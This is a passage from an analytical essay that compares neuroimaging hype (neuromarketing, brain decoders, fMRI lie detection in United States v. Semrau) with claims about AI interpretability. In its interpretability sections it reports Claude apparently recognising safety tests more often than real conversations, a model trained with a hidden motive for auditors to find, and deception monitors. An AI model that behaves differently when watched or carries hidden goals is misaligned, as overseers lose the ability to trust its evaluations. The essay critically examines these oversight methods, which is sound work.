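Poldrack drafted another letter, and this time 44 other neuroscientists signed it. They cited the same figure as Yarkoni, that the insula is active in up to a third of imaging studies, and added that in studies of decision making it is more often associated with negative emotions than positive. The 2007 letter had no such figure, but by 2011 Poldrack and Yarkoni had built Neurosynth, which let them count how many studies reported activity in a given region.

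The Times had printed a shortened version of the letter by 4 October, and Poldrack posted the full text on his own site. Yarkoni, who had signed it, complained that the editors had cut it "till it almost disappeared". The scientific argument seems to have survived the cuts, since Research Live's trade report on the letter, *Lindstrom brain science claims ‘unsupported’*, mentions the one-third figure, the link to negative emotions and the point that a brain region rarely matches a single mental state.

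The main passages cut from the letter appear to have criticized the newspaper. In the full version, the signatories recalled the 2007 letter and remarked on how often the Times urges policy makers to respect peer-reviewed evidence. Research Live reports neither passage, but quotes a milder complaint, missing from the full version, that the claims "lack scientific validity". Without the reminder of the 2007 letter, a reader would have taken the column for an isolated mistake.

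In *NYT seduced by neuroscience again*, Nyhan concluded that the newspaper had not learned its lesson. This is a fair verdict on the result, but two columns in four years are a small sample, and nobody outside the Times knows whether its editors turned down others because of the 2007 letter. Anyone there who remembered the letter could have asked Lindstrom for his data or called one of its 17 signatories. But a letter to the editor corrects one article and has no mechanism to ensure such checks four years later, when a different editor may be reading the next one.

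The critics did get better at correcting claims, with more signatures, a number to cite and blog posts that appeared almost at once. But Lindstrom's column was already the most emailed article on the newspaper's site when Yarkoni published his critique. One of Yarkoni's readers, who worked in marketing, wrote that they had believed an earlier Lindstrom book "hook, line, and sinker" and now looked at all such books more sceptically. This was only one reader, but also a potential customer, and the 2007 letter had not been written with customers in mind.

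### The industry reviews itself

The ARF had already begun to examine neuromarketing, because its members kept asking which vendors to hire. The review ran from 2010 to early 2011. Eight vendors collected data on the same set of commercials, using their normal procedures, and wrote their usual reports. Academics who specialized in each method evaluated the reports, and a panel of senior researchers then discussed the evaluations with the vendors and sponsors. The sponsors included General Motors, American Express and several television networks, which buy this research and so have good reason to check whether it works.

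The reviewers said the methods showed promise but generally needed more validation, clearer definitions, more documentation and more statistical precision. The ARF advised clients to ask vendors whether their procedures were "black boxes", and which findings were statistically significant and which were only interpretation. It also planned a network of independent experts for clients to consult. Duane Varan, who led the project, told Research Live that clients had not really known where to go for such advice, and that the existing arrangement relied on vendors' own advisory boards (*ARF reveals results from neuromarketing review and plans expert network*).

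Yet Stipp and Woodard called it "competitive folly" for advertisers to wait until the field settled down, and encouraged them to use the measures early in the creative process, even without tests of statistical significance. This advice is surprising after the dead salmon study, but it isn't absurd, because a director who recuts a scene in response to a false positive can still test the new version with an ordinary audience. The danger is that a client will treat a result without a significance test as a reliable measurement.

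Varan, Lang and colleagues, several of them academics, later reanalysed the vendors' results in *How Reliable Are Neuromarketers' Measures of Advertising Effectiveness* and found "no common truth" among the vendors. Some of the disagreement may come from vendors using one word, such as "attention", for different things. Even then, the advice a client received would depend on which firm it hired. According to WARC, a marketing information service, the researchers wanted vendors to compete as opinion pollsters do, on the quality of their data rather than on having a unique measure.

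The ARF could not force vendors to change. It could publish criticism and suggest questions for clients to ask, but a vendor that disliked the questions could look for clients who didn't ask them. Participation in the review was also voluntary, and the eight vendors that took part were a small share of the industry. NeuroFocus, which Slate described as perhaps the best-known neuromarketing company, was not among them.

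The Neuromarketing Science & Business Association (NMSBA), a trade association, announced a code of ethics on 9 November 2012. Nagel (2012) explained that the code was meant to restore public confidence in neuromarketers, protect the privacy of volunteers and protect buyers. Corporate vendors must accept the code to be members, so the association can in principle expel a firm that breaks it, though firms can sell brain scans without being members.

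The first version of the code also included a rule that members "shall not publicly denigrate the work of other neuromarketing researchers". A member could have broken this rule by accurately warning the public that a rival's study was worthless. The association dropped the rule in a revision two months later (NMSBA, 2013). The same revision defined neuromarketing insights as "informed deductions" from the amount of brain activity that marketing produces, a definition that could also describe Lindstrom's conclusion about love.

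### Can brain data predict sales?

The best defence of neuromarketing doesn't rely on reverse inference. Roger Dooley, who writes Neuroscience Marketing, argued in the discussion of Lindstrom's column that a marketer doesn't need to know whether a brain pattern means love or "wow, cool!" as long as it reliably appears for products that people like and not for duller ones. Researchers can test this against sales and check whether a questionnaire would have done as well for far less money.

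Several studies favour the brain data. Gregory Berns and Sara Moore, whose work Kable lists, scanned 27 adolescents while they listened to 15-second clips of songs, and later compared the scans with three years of sales figures. Songs that produced more activity in the ventral striatum, part of the reward system, tended to sell more copies. The adolescents' own ratings did not predict sales.

In another study on Kable's list, Emily Falk and her colleagues showed smokers television advertisements from three campaigns for a telephone line that helps people quit. Ranking the campaigns by activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex gave the same order as ranking them by the increase in calls after each one, whereas the smokers' own predictions did not. The researchers had chosen the region based on earlier work, which avoids the problem of hand-picked voxels. But three campaigns can be ranked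 in only six ways, so a random ranking would be right one time in six. The study also measured calls to a free helpline, which are not quite the same as sales.

Other researchers have tested how well several methods predict advertising elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when a company spends one percent more on advertising. Of the brain and body measures they tried, fMRI improved predictions the most when added to questionnaires.

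These results are better than the critics of 2004 might have expected. They are less helpful to the firms, because most of the 16 companies in Fisher's survey did not offer fMRI, and a published result about the striatum does not validate a vendor's secret "engagement" score. To validate its score, a vendor would have to test it against sales and let outsiders examine the results. The ARF's reviewers and the participating vendors agreed that neuromarketing should complement established methods, not replace them.

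### Who checks the companies that read AI models?

Companies have a commercial interest in interpretability too. Nick Cammarata works at Goodfire, a business built on the idea that people can understand models from the inside, so his optimistic post about neurons also made his employer's field look more valuable. Anthropic mainly sells access to Claude, and the interpretability evidence in its system cards may reassure customers about the product.

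Anthropic has published much more about its methods than most neuromarketing firms have. Other researchers can train SAEs on any model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public and repeat an analysis on an exact copy of the model, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But Claude's weights are secret, so an outsider who doubts a finding about its internal features needs Anthropic's permission to check it, whereas anyone who doubted Lindstrom could have recruited 16 other young people and rented a scanner. If a rival keeps its weights secret, its customers also need its permission to check findings about its models.

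Interpretability vendors appear to have no industry review like the ARF's and no trade code like the NMSBA's. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is no substitute, because the company writes the goals, reports on its own progress and can retire a goal when it likes. A bank that wants to compare two firms' deception monitors would have to arrange the comparison itself.

Such a comparison could be more informative than the ARF's because researchers can plant a flaw in a model, as in the exercise Amodei cited, and so know the right answer, whereas a viewer's true level of engagement is unknown. An independent reviewer could give every vendor the same open models, only some of which have planted flaws, and publish how many flaws each vendor found and how many false alarms it raised. This could show whether the vendors' methods work without making those methods public.

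Vendors might decline to take part, since nobody could force them. Buyers would have more influence than critics, because a bank or a government department could refuse to buy a monitor from any firm that had not been through the test. General Motors and American Express could have done the same with neuromarketing firms but apparently never did.

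## Mind-reading headlines: decoders, lie detectors, newsrooms and courts

A decoder is a statistical model that uses patterns of brain activity to predict what a person is seeing, hearing or thinking. Researchers who build decoders can check their results more easily than neuromarketing firms can, because when they choose the picture or story, they can count how often the prediction is right. Newspapers have still called the results mind reading.

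### Picking a photograph from a list

The simplest decoder is a classifier, like the one Poldrack suggested training on spiders and snakes. Researchers train it on most of a volunteer's scans and test it on the rest. It can choose only among the categories it was trained on. *Image identification from brain activity using the population receptive field model* explains that a classifier trained on houses and faces cannot tell animals from trees. If the volunteer looks at a tree, the classifier will still output "house" or "face".

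In 2008 Kendrick Kay, Jack Gallant and two colleagues got around this limit in *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*. They built an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from a picture. Two of the four researchers looked at 1,750 photographs in the scanner over several sessions, and the team used these scans to fit the model to each voxel in the visual areas. The same two then looked at 120 new photographs. For each scan, the decoder chose the photograph whose predicted activity was most similar to the measured activity.

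Suppose the model predicts [5, 1] in two voxels for a zebra, [1, 5] for a bridge and [3, 3] for a bowl of fruit. If the scan gives [4.6, 1.5], the decoder chooses the zebra, even if no picture of a zebra was among the 1,750.

The decoder chose correctly for 92 percent of the new photographs with one volunteer and 72 percent with the other. Guessing would have been right less than 1 percent of the time. These figures come from averaging 13 viewings of each photograph. With a single viewing, accuracy fell to 51 and 32 percent.

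This was a remarkable result, but the decoder only had to choose from a list that always included the right answer. If a volunteer had shut her eyes and thought about her grandmother, it would still have picked one of the 120 photographs, because one of them always fits best. Vision also suits this method unusually well, because researchers know far more about how the visual areas respond to edges and shapes than about how the brain represents a worry or a plan. Still, journalists had some basis for the comparison with mind reading, since Kay and his colleagues began their paper by asking readers to imagine a general brain-reading device.

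An accuracy figure means little unless readers know how many possible answers there were. *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025), a reanalysis of a Japanese study of imagined pictures, cites a news story headlined "AI-generated imaging using brain activity hits record 75% accuracy". In the Japanese study, Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima compared each reconstruction with the picture the volunteer was imagining and with one wrong picture. The reconstruction was closer to the right picture about 75 percent of the time, but guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. Many readers of the headline must have thought that three-quarters of the pictures were reconstructed correctly.

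### Sixteen hours of stories

Decoding language is harder because nobody can list every sentence a person might hear. Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tried it in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023). Three volunteers each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in an fMRI scanner, and the team built an encoding model of how each brain responded to the meaning of phrases.

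The blood response to a word lasts about ten seconds. A speaker may say more than 20 other words in that time, so each scan mixes the responses to many words. To handle this, the team added a language model, an early version of GPT, which generated possible continuations of the sentence. The encoding model predicted the brain activity for each continuation, and the decoder kept those whose predictions best fitted the scans.

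The output was a loose paraphrase. When a speaker said she didn't have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who had not even started learning to drive. According to the university, the text closely matched the intended meaning about half the time. The decoder also recovered some of the gist when volunteers silently told themselves a story. This is closer to decoding free thought than Kay's work with photographs was, though the volunteers were rehearsing short stories that the researchers knew.

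The decoder worked only on people who cooperated. A decoder trained on other people's brain activity did barely better than chance, and volunteers could defeat one trained on their own by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. Huth has dismissed the mind-reading side of the work as a parlor trick. The New York Times headline was "A.I. Is Getting Better at Mind-Reading", and the Guardian announced that AI had made non-invasive mind-reading possible.

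The authors also qualified their reassurance about cooperation, warning that later decoders might avoid these requirements and that people could misuse even inaccurate output. In 2025 Tang and Huth cut the training time for a new person to about an hour. They had the newcomer watch silent films that earlier volunteers had also watched, and used the two sets of scans to translate one brain's activity into the other's. The newcomer still has to lie motionless in a scanner and pay attention, but within two years the 16 hours of training could no longer be relied on as a protection.

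Other teams want to decode brain activity without an MRI scanner. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) used EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that neurons produce. They trained a decoder on recordings of 723 people reading or hearing five million words in three languages. It outperformed earlier methods and could identify some words that were absent from its training. It worked better with MEG than with EEG, and for reading than for listening. The results seem to be a step towards decoding individual words, as the title indicates, rather than a finished method.

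Some of the same researchers, who work at Meta, also asked 35 volunteers to memorize short sentences and type them. Their decoder got an average of 32 percent of the characters wrong with MEG (19 percent for the best volunteers) and 67 percent wrong with EEG. The volunteers moved their fingers to type, so the decoder could use signals that control the hands, which a person who is only thinking a sentence doesn't produce.

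### Fluent output from a weak signal

The language model in Tang's decoder made its output readable, which can mislead. Suppose a decoder recovers only "dog", "park" and "rain" from a volunteer's brain activity. A language model can turn these into "We walked the dog in the park until it began to rain", filling in the rest based on what people usually say about dogs. But the volunteer may have heard that the dog had run off in the rain, so nobody got to the park.

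*Brain-CLIPLM*, a recent system for EEG, openly uses this division of labour. Its designers consider EEG too noisy to specify a whole sentence, so they first recover a few "semantic anchors" and then have a language model reconstruct a sentence around them. This is a sensible design, but a reader who sees only the finished sentence can't tell which words are anchors.

Pictures raise the same problem. Several teams have fed the output of a decoder into a diffusion model, the kind of AI that makes photorealistic images from a written description. If the decoder recovers only "a plane in the sky", the diffusion model will still draw a crisp plane with windows and a tail fin. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), Ken Shirakawa, Yukiyasu Kamitani and colleagues tested how much of such pictures comes from the brain. Recent methods had produced striking results on the Natural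 Scenes Dataset, a large public collection of brain scans, but the reconstructions were poor when the team applied the same methods to a different set of scans.

Shirakawa and colleagues traced part of the failure to the original collection, whose pictures fall into a limited number of clusters. The same clusters appear in the training and test sets, so a decoder that has learned to recognize "plane" can do well on a new picture of a plane without recovering anything specific to it. They also found that training on clustered pictures restricts a decoder's output, so a picture of an unfamiliar kind comes out looking like a familiar one. They concluded that the realism came from sorting brain activity into known categories and then using the diffusion model to make up the details.

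Their test covers particular methods and does not rule out genuine reconstruction. It does show that a decoder that scores well on held-out pictures, and appears to reconstruct them, may only be classifying them. Other researchers can easily run the same check by trying a decoder on pictures unlike any in its training set.

### What the press office adds

The paper by Tang and his colleagues has "semantic reconstruction" in its title. The university's press release announced a decoder that "can reveal stories in people's minds", which was already close to a newspaper headline about mind-reading.

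Petroc Sumner, Chris Chambers and colleagues measured this kind of drift in a 2014 study in the medical journal BMJ. They compared 462 press releases on health research from 20 leading British universities with the original papers and 668 news stories. A third of the releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper did, and 40 percent gave readers more direct advice. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81 percent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 percent when the release did not.

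So journalists added some exaggeration, but much of it was already in the press releases. The comparison can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since a scientist who talks up a finding to the press office may also talk it up to a reporter. Most universities ask scientists to approve press releases, so the scientists usually had a chance to remove the exaggeration.

Several members of the team later ran a randomized trial with nine press offices and 312 press releases, which Adams and colleagues published in 2019 as *Claims of causality in health news*. They edited some releases so that the headline and main claims matched the strength of the evidence. News headlines based on these releases matched the evidence 56 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the other releases. The gain was small partly because press officers could undo the edits and some of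 the unedited releases were already careful. When the researchers instead grouped releases by whether the version sent out matched the evidence, the figures were 60 percent for those that did and 32 percent for those that didn't. But this comparison was not randomized, and cautious offices may differ in other ways.

The trial's most useful result was that about 55 percent of the releases in each group made the news, so the more careful wording doesn't seem to have reduced coverage. Both studies were about health claims, though, and careful wording might reduce coverage of a decoder, because "mind reading" is much more exciting than "semantic reconstruction".

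### United States v. Semrau

Newspapers can print weak claims about brain scans, but American federal judges must decide whether expert testimony is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, ran two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors charged him with fraud over the companies' bills to public health insurers. He said he had acted in good faith and offered brain scans to prove it.

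The scans came from Cephos, a company whose head, Steven Laken, had patented a lie-detection test. Laken compared Semrau's brain activity while he answered questions about billing with his activity during neutral questions, and looked for differences that other people had shown when lying. This is a reverse inference. Laken put the test's accuracy in laboratory studies at 86 to 97 percent, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Semrau*, a summary of the case for law students.

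Semrau passed the first scan and failed the second, which covered a different set of bills. Laken thought Semrau had been tired and scanned him again, and he passed. If an examiner repeats a test after a bad result, more people will pass than the published error rate suggests.

The trial court held a hearing in 2010. Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability* lists the four factors the judge had to consider, which come from a Supreme Court case called Daubert:

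1. whether anyone can test the method, and has tested it
2. whether it has been through peer review and publication
3. its known or potential error rate, and whether standards control its use
4. whether scientists generally accept it

The judge found Laken qualified to testify, and the method did reasonably well on the first two factors but failed on the others. In the laboratory, researchers had told volunteers to take a ring or a watch and then lie about it. Those volunteers did not face prison, and they were younger than Semrau, who was in his sixties. *the new lie detector test* (2012), a post on a blog about the appeals court, points out that even a supporter of the technology had raised the problem of real-world use in his testimony.

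A single accuracy figure would not have settled the matter anyway. In a 2009 study that Laken co-wrote, the test flagged all nine volunteers who had committed a mock crime, but also 10 of the 15 who had not. *More on Semrau* (2012), a post on a blog about scientific evidence, called it encouraging that the appeals court recognized the need for two numbers.

That court upheld the ruling in September 2012. In the opinion, Judge Jane Stranch (2012) noted that no court had decided the question before. Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) reports that the judges relied on two rules. Rule 702 requires scientific testimony to be reliable, and Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence that is more likely to mislead a jury than to inform it. Semrau had taken the tests without telling the prosecution, so he risked nothing by failing one. Laken could also say only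 that Semrau had been truthful overall, not that any particular answer was true, so a jury would have had to guess which denials the scan supported.

Unlike the neuroscientists' letters, the ruling kept a claim from reaching the people it was meant to persuade. It also raised objections that a better method could one day overcome. Day on Torts' *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* reproduces a passage in which the judges accepted that this might happen and quoted Laken's confidence in his test: "I would subject myself to this over a jury any day."

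Cephos could still sell scans outside court after the ruling. The ABA Journal's headline, *In Case of First Impression, 6th Circuit Nixes Lie-Detecting MRI*, called the machine "lie-detecting" even though the court had doubted that it could detect lies.

### "Turning Claude's thoughts into text"

In May 2026 Anthropic researchers introduced a decoder for language models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. They train one copy to turn an activation (here, the whole list of numbers at one point in the text) into a short written explanation. The other copy sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the numbers. The pair is a natural language autoencoder (NLA), and it earns a better score when the rebuilt numbers are closer to the originals:

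score = 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (squared error of always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 means the explanation was no help in reconstructing the activations, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The NLAs in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their explanations carry a good deal of information about the activations. But an explanation can score well even if some of its sentences are false.

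Some of the NLA's sentences are false. Its output for a text about Korean historical records wrongly stated that the text referred to a particular chronicle. Its output for a couplet about a rabbit included a supposed quotation about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about the general theme were more often right than specific ones, as were claims that recurred at neighbouring points in the text. Similarly, in the decoded story about the driver's licence, the gist survived but a language model supplied the details.

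The risk is greater for claims about what a model "believes", because nobody can check them against the text. The researchers acknowledge that the explaining model could add its own inferences. To get training started, they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages and describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each. They say this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, concludes that the explanations sound like an inner monologue partly because of those examples.

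The method has earned some trust through checks that did not depend on it, which count for more than how plausible its explanations sound. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Well before the answer began, the NLA's explanations repeatedly described the user as really being a Russian speaker. The team searched the training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language.

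Anthropic has drawn the most attention to what the NLAs indicated about safety tests. If a model can detect that it is being tested, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Anthropic's post *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reported that NLAs "indicate that Claude is aware it is being evaluated" on 26 percent of problems in a popular coding test and in less than 1 percent of real conversations.

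The researchers are more careful about such percentages. They examined 50 random points in each answer and counted the answer as aware if the explanation at any of those points mentioned a test, a rule they call arbitrary. Suppose each explanation has a 0.6 percent chance of mentioning a test, independently of the others. Then checking 10 points would flag 6 percent of answers, checking 50 would flag 26 percent, and checking 200 would flag 70 percent. The 26 percent is therefore not the share of problems on which Claude knew about the test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare one set of answers with another. Used that way, the gap between 26 percent and less than 1 percent is good evidence that something differs between the two sets. They also showed that the figure tended to fall when they made the test questions more realistic.

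The post also describes an exercise in which an AI auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3 percent without one. This is a large improvement on a very hard task, but the auditor with an NLA still failed in at least 85 percent of attempts.

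Anthropic lists the method's faults near the end of the post and says the most important is that explanations can be wrong, but the post's subtitle is "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, published an article titled *Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders: How Researchers Can Now Read Claude's Thoughts*. Glitchwire, a small news site, told readers that activations encode what the model is thinking at any given moment. Neither had to invent this description, because the announcement already used the word "thoughts". Sumner's team found the same pattern in health news, though in this case Anthropic both did the research and wrote the announcement.

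### A workspace, and headlines about consciousness

Two months later Anthropic published a larger claim. According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's work is unconscious, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared "workspace" that many other systems can read. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that something like this workspace has developed in Claude.

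The team looked for activations that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. A small change to an activation alters the activations in the final layer, which determine the next word. The team measured these effects and averaged them over a thousand texts. The averages form a table for each layer, known as a Jacobian, so the method is called the Jacobian lens. Multiplying an activation by the table gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce. The team calls the patterns behind these words the J-space.

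In several experiments, researchers changed the J-space and watched the model's output. They asked for the capital, language, continent and currency of France while replacing the "France" pattern with the "China" one, and the model answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. They also gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. It seems to use the J-space for some tasks and not for others, much as people can speak grammatically without thinking about grammar.

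The paper's title is unhedged, but the text contains many caveats. Gurnee and colleagues write that the J-space shares only some of the brain workspace's architecture, and they take no position on whether Claude has experiences. The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token (a word or piece of a word), and some of its readings make no sense. They also don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch a dangerous plan, since a well-practised habit might bypass the J-space.

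Anthropic invited outsiders to comment and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory, called the finding a landmark. They also objected that the first draft did not demonstrate "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace, and the Anthropic team added experiments in response. They are not ideal judges of the result, because their theory gains from it, and Dehaene also acknowledges using Claude to help draft the commentary. But they knew which tests to ask for, and they still list large differences between language models and the brain, including the models' lack of self-sustaining activity.

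Researchers at Eleos AI Research and Rethink Priorities, who study whether AI systems might be conscious, were less sure that the J-space is a global workspace and remained very uncertain about conscious experience. Neel Nanda, who leads a rival interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced models have a kind of working memory and that the lens can read part of it. But he expects many false positives and declined to judge the comparison with the brain, which he considers the least interesting part.

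The public version of Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) states early on that its findings don't tell us whether Claude is conscious in the way people are. It also describes words that are on the model's "mind" and patterns that "light up", a phrase that brain-imaging researchers have long regretted. Its longest caveats are in a section headed "What about consciousness?".

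*J-Space: Yet Another LLM Mind Reader?* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, complained within a week that the headlines were announcing the discovery of consciousness. The law firm Paul, Weiss devoted a podcast to the paper, Forrest and Caravello's *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?*, whose title puts the claim as a question. Bownds's blog summary, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), also has a question for a title. It describes the workspace as a proposed explanation of conscious access and the model's version as "functionally like" it.

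The headlines about consciousness went beyond anything in the paper. But only a technical distinction separates "conscious access", meaning information that a system can report and use, from "consciousness", meaning an experience that feels like something. Few readers know the distinction and a headline has no room to explain it, so a company that borrows the vocabulary of consciousness research can predict headlines like these.

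### Who can turn the evidence away?

In principle, a court could treat interpretability evidence as it treated Semrau's scans, because Rule 702 covers expert testimony on any technical subject. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files, and the customer's expert offers an NLA explanation as proof that the agent knew it was doing harm. The judge could ask the Daubert questions. Anthropic has released code and trained NLAs for several open models, so others can test the method. Its researchers have measured how often the explanations misdescribe a text, but they have no error rate for claims about what a model knew. They say a model's beliefs are unobservable. That makes the evidence weaker on this point than Laken's, because he tested volunteers who were known to be lying.

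Few uses of interpretability will come before a judge, however. Anthropic used NLAs in its checks on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them, and decided for itself how much weight the results deserved. Objections from the invited commentators on the workspace paper led to new experiments, but Anthropic chose the commentators, and none of them could have stopped publication.

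A regulator's position is closer to a judge's. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate the most capable general-purpose models itself and, if it finds a serious risk, require a company to restrict or withdraw one. An official who found a set of NLA excerpts unconvincing could therefore ask for better evidence. But the Act has no list like the Daubert factors for deciding when a reading of a model's activations is reliable.

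## Critical neuroscience and the study of persuasive brain images

The letters and court rulings dealt with claims already made. In July 2008 researchers from several disciplines met at McGill University in Montreal to discuss an earlier stage, when a laboratory decides what to study, whom to scan and what to call the result. They named their project critical neuroscience, and Choudhury, Nagel and Slaby (2009) set out its programme in *Critical Neuroscience*.

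The word "critical" refers partly to the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who argued that supposedly neutral knowledge often serves powerful interests. Choudhury, Nagel and Slaby wanted scientists to trace how some part of mental life becomes an accepted fact about the brain, and how politics, money, reporters and popular beliefs influence that process. Addiction researchers, for example, might ask who decided which habits count as addictions, whether a drug company is paying for the work, and why all the volunteers are students. The answers could help them design a better experiment.

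Choudhury and her colleagues criticize neuroscience without rejecting it. They think facts about the brain have a firm basis in nature, but that people always establish them for some purpose and with some set of categories. They say this does not make them relativists. Their proposed first topics were drugs that act on the brain, the role of culture in psychiatry, and brain images as evidence in court. On the court evidence, they referred readers to the website of Cephos, whose head tried to testify for Lorne Semrau at a hearing a year later.

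### Sex differences as an example

Research on sex differences offers an example of what such questions can uncover. A team led by Madhura Ingalhalikar used diffusion tensor imaging, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, to map the connections in the brains of 949 people. Males had proportionally more connections within each half of the brain, and females had more between the halves, according to *Gender on the Brain*, a case study of how the finding reached the public. The team suggested that this pattern might underlie a range of differences in ability and behaviour.

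A map of brain connections does not measure ability or behaviour, so researchers have to infer what the connections mean for either. *Recommendations for sex/gender neuroimaging research* warns that they can easily rely on stereotypes to do this, a special case of reverse inference. Suppose women show more activity than men in some region while reading a map, and both sexes read the map equally well. One team could conclude that women are better at using the region, and another that they have to work harder. Research groups have in fact made such opposite assumptions about the same region, each in line with a stereotype.

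Many studies compare the sexes, which is easy because most laboratories already record whether a volunteer is male or female, so the comparison requires no extra data. If 100 laboratories test for a difference at a threshold of 0.05 and none exists, about five will find one by chance. If only those five mention the comparison, readers will see five positive results and no negative ones. *Potential Reporting Bias in Neuroimaging Studies of Sex Differences* points to evidence that such reporting biases are common and that most imaging studies are too small.

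A good statistician could have made that point without any critical theory, but critical neuroscience adds more about what happens after a study is published. People who read that women's brains are built for empathy may choose their jobs accordingly, and a later study may then find a larger difference between the sexes. The philosopher Ian Hacking calls this a looping effect. Correcting for multiple comparisons would not reveal it, because the larger difference would be real.

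### Neurorealism and what newspapers printed

Eric Racine and his colleagues, who study the ethics of neuroscience, used the term "neurorealism" for a common habit in press coverage of treating an experience as more real or objective because it shows up on a brain scan. A newspaper would be doing this if it announced that chronic back pain "is real after all" because patients' scans differ from other people's. The patients already knew they were in pain, and a scan that found no difference would not have shown that they were pretending. Racine's team also described neuro-essentialism, which equates a person with their brain, and neuro-policy, the use of brain research to promote a political cause.

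*Brain Imaging* (Racine, Bar-Ilan and Illes, 2006) examined a decade of press coverage of fMRI and found that articles discussed scientific validity and interpretation more often than ethics. This is a little better than the 2007 election column might lead one to expect, although an article can also discuss validity by quoting a scientist who praises fMRI.

In 2012 Cliodhna O'Connor and her colleagues published an analysis of 3,000 British press articles from the previous decade about brain research of every kind. Almost half gave readers advice on diet or lifestyle that would supposedly improve or protect their brains, as the team later reported in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. No other subject was nearly as common. The neuroscientists who wrote to the Times were therefore fighting a fairly small part of the hype, because their objection to reverse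 inference didn't address this kind of advice.

Such counts also don't measure how much of the coverage readers absorb. In focus groups, teenagers said that research on the "teen brain" was important but had little to do with how they understood themselves. People with a diagnosis such as depression seem to engage more with brain-based explanations, perhaps because they find them more useful.

### Did laboratories change?

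From the start, some doubted whether critical neuroscience would reach the laboratory. Neuroanthropology's *The Three Aspects of Critical Neuroscience* (2008), a report on the Montreal workshop, said that a critical perspective could help neuroscientists analyse their own work, but found more critique than neuroscience at the meeting. Stacey Smith later made a related objection to a paper by Slaby, summarized in Centre for Medical Humanities' *Jan Slaby*. She argued that critics who work from the top down have almost decided in advance what to examine, such as institutions and public discourse, and may miss the accidents and surprises that affect what a laboratory finds.

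The most detailed objection came from people who had attended the movement's events and admired much of its work. In *What's so critical about Critical Neuroscience?*, Fitzgerald, Matusall and colleagues (2014) argued that critics had relied too much on social and historical context and had underestimated what experiments can do. An experiment that follows the usual rules and ignores politics can still overturn an assumption with political consequences.

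Their example was a 2010 study by Bahador Bahrami and colleagues. Two people looked at two displays and said which one contained a pattern with slightly higher contrast. Each answered alone, and if they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. The researchers had worked out beforehand how well a pair would do under four assumptions: that they tossed a coin, followed whichever person had been right more often, told each other how confident they were, or somehow shared exactly what they had seen.

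The results fitted the third assumption. Two people who compared their confidence could do better than the better of them did alone, as long as their eyesight for the task was similar and they judged their own accuracy fairly well. Fitzgerald and his colleagues contrasted this with a long tradition in social psychology, including Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which other people mostly lead the individual astray. Bahrami's team had challenged that tradition without mentioning ideology. But the study relied on judgements of simple displays, so it is a better example of critical psychology than of a critical use of brain scans.

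There is little sign that the movement's own demands changed what laboratories did. It had asked neuroscientists to pay more attention to culture. Years later, *A Call for Greater Attention to Culture* reviewed 80 publications on the adolescent brain and found that 99 percent had used samples from Western countries. Only 22 percent described the volunteers' racial or ethnic background in detail, and 18 percent their socioeconomic status. The review pooled research from several years and did not try to measure the 2009 article's influence, but these figures give little reason to think it was large.

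Supporters of critical neuroscience would reply that laboratory practice is only part of what they want to change. *Steps towards a critical neuroscience* (Slaby, 2010) describes the purpose of critique as adding to scientific accounts and bringing in people whose concerns the experts leave out. A study of addiction could meet that standard without changing any scanning protocols. This aim is reasonable, but so broad that it would be hard to tell if the project had failed.

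Slaby and Choudhury also wrote in 2018 that neuroscientists had become more self-aware and that methodologically suspect studies had become much harder to publish. The surveys of statistical correction support their claim of progress. They cited the dead salmon study as a case of "experimental irony", in which neuroscientists use their own methods to expose a weakness in those methods. But Bennett's team didn't need the Frankfurt School's ideas to do this, so the study fits Fitzgerald's argument at least as well as Slaby and Choudhury's.

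### Do brain pictures make bad arguments convincing?

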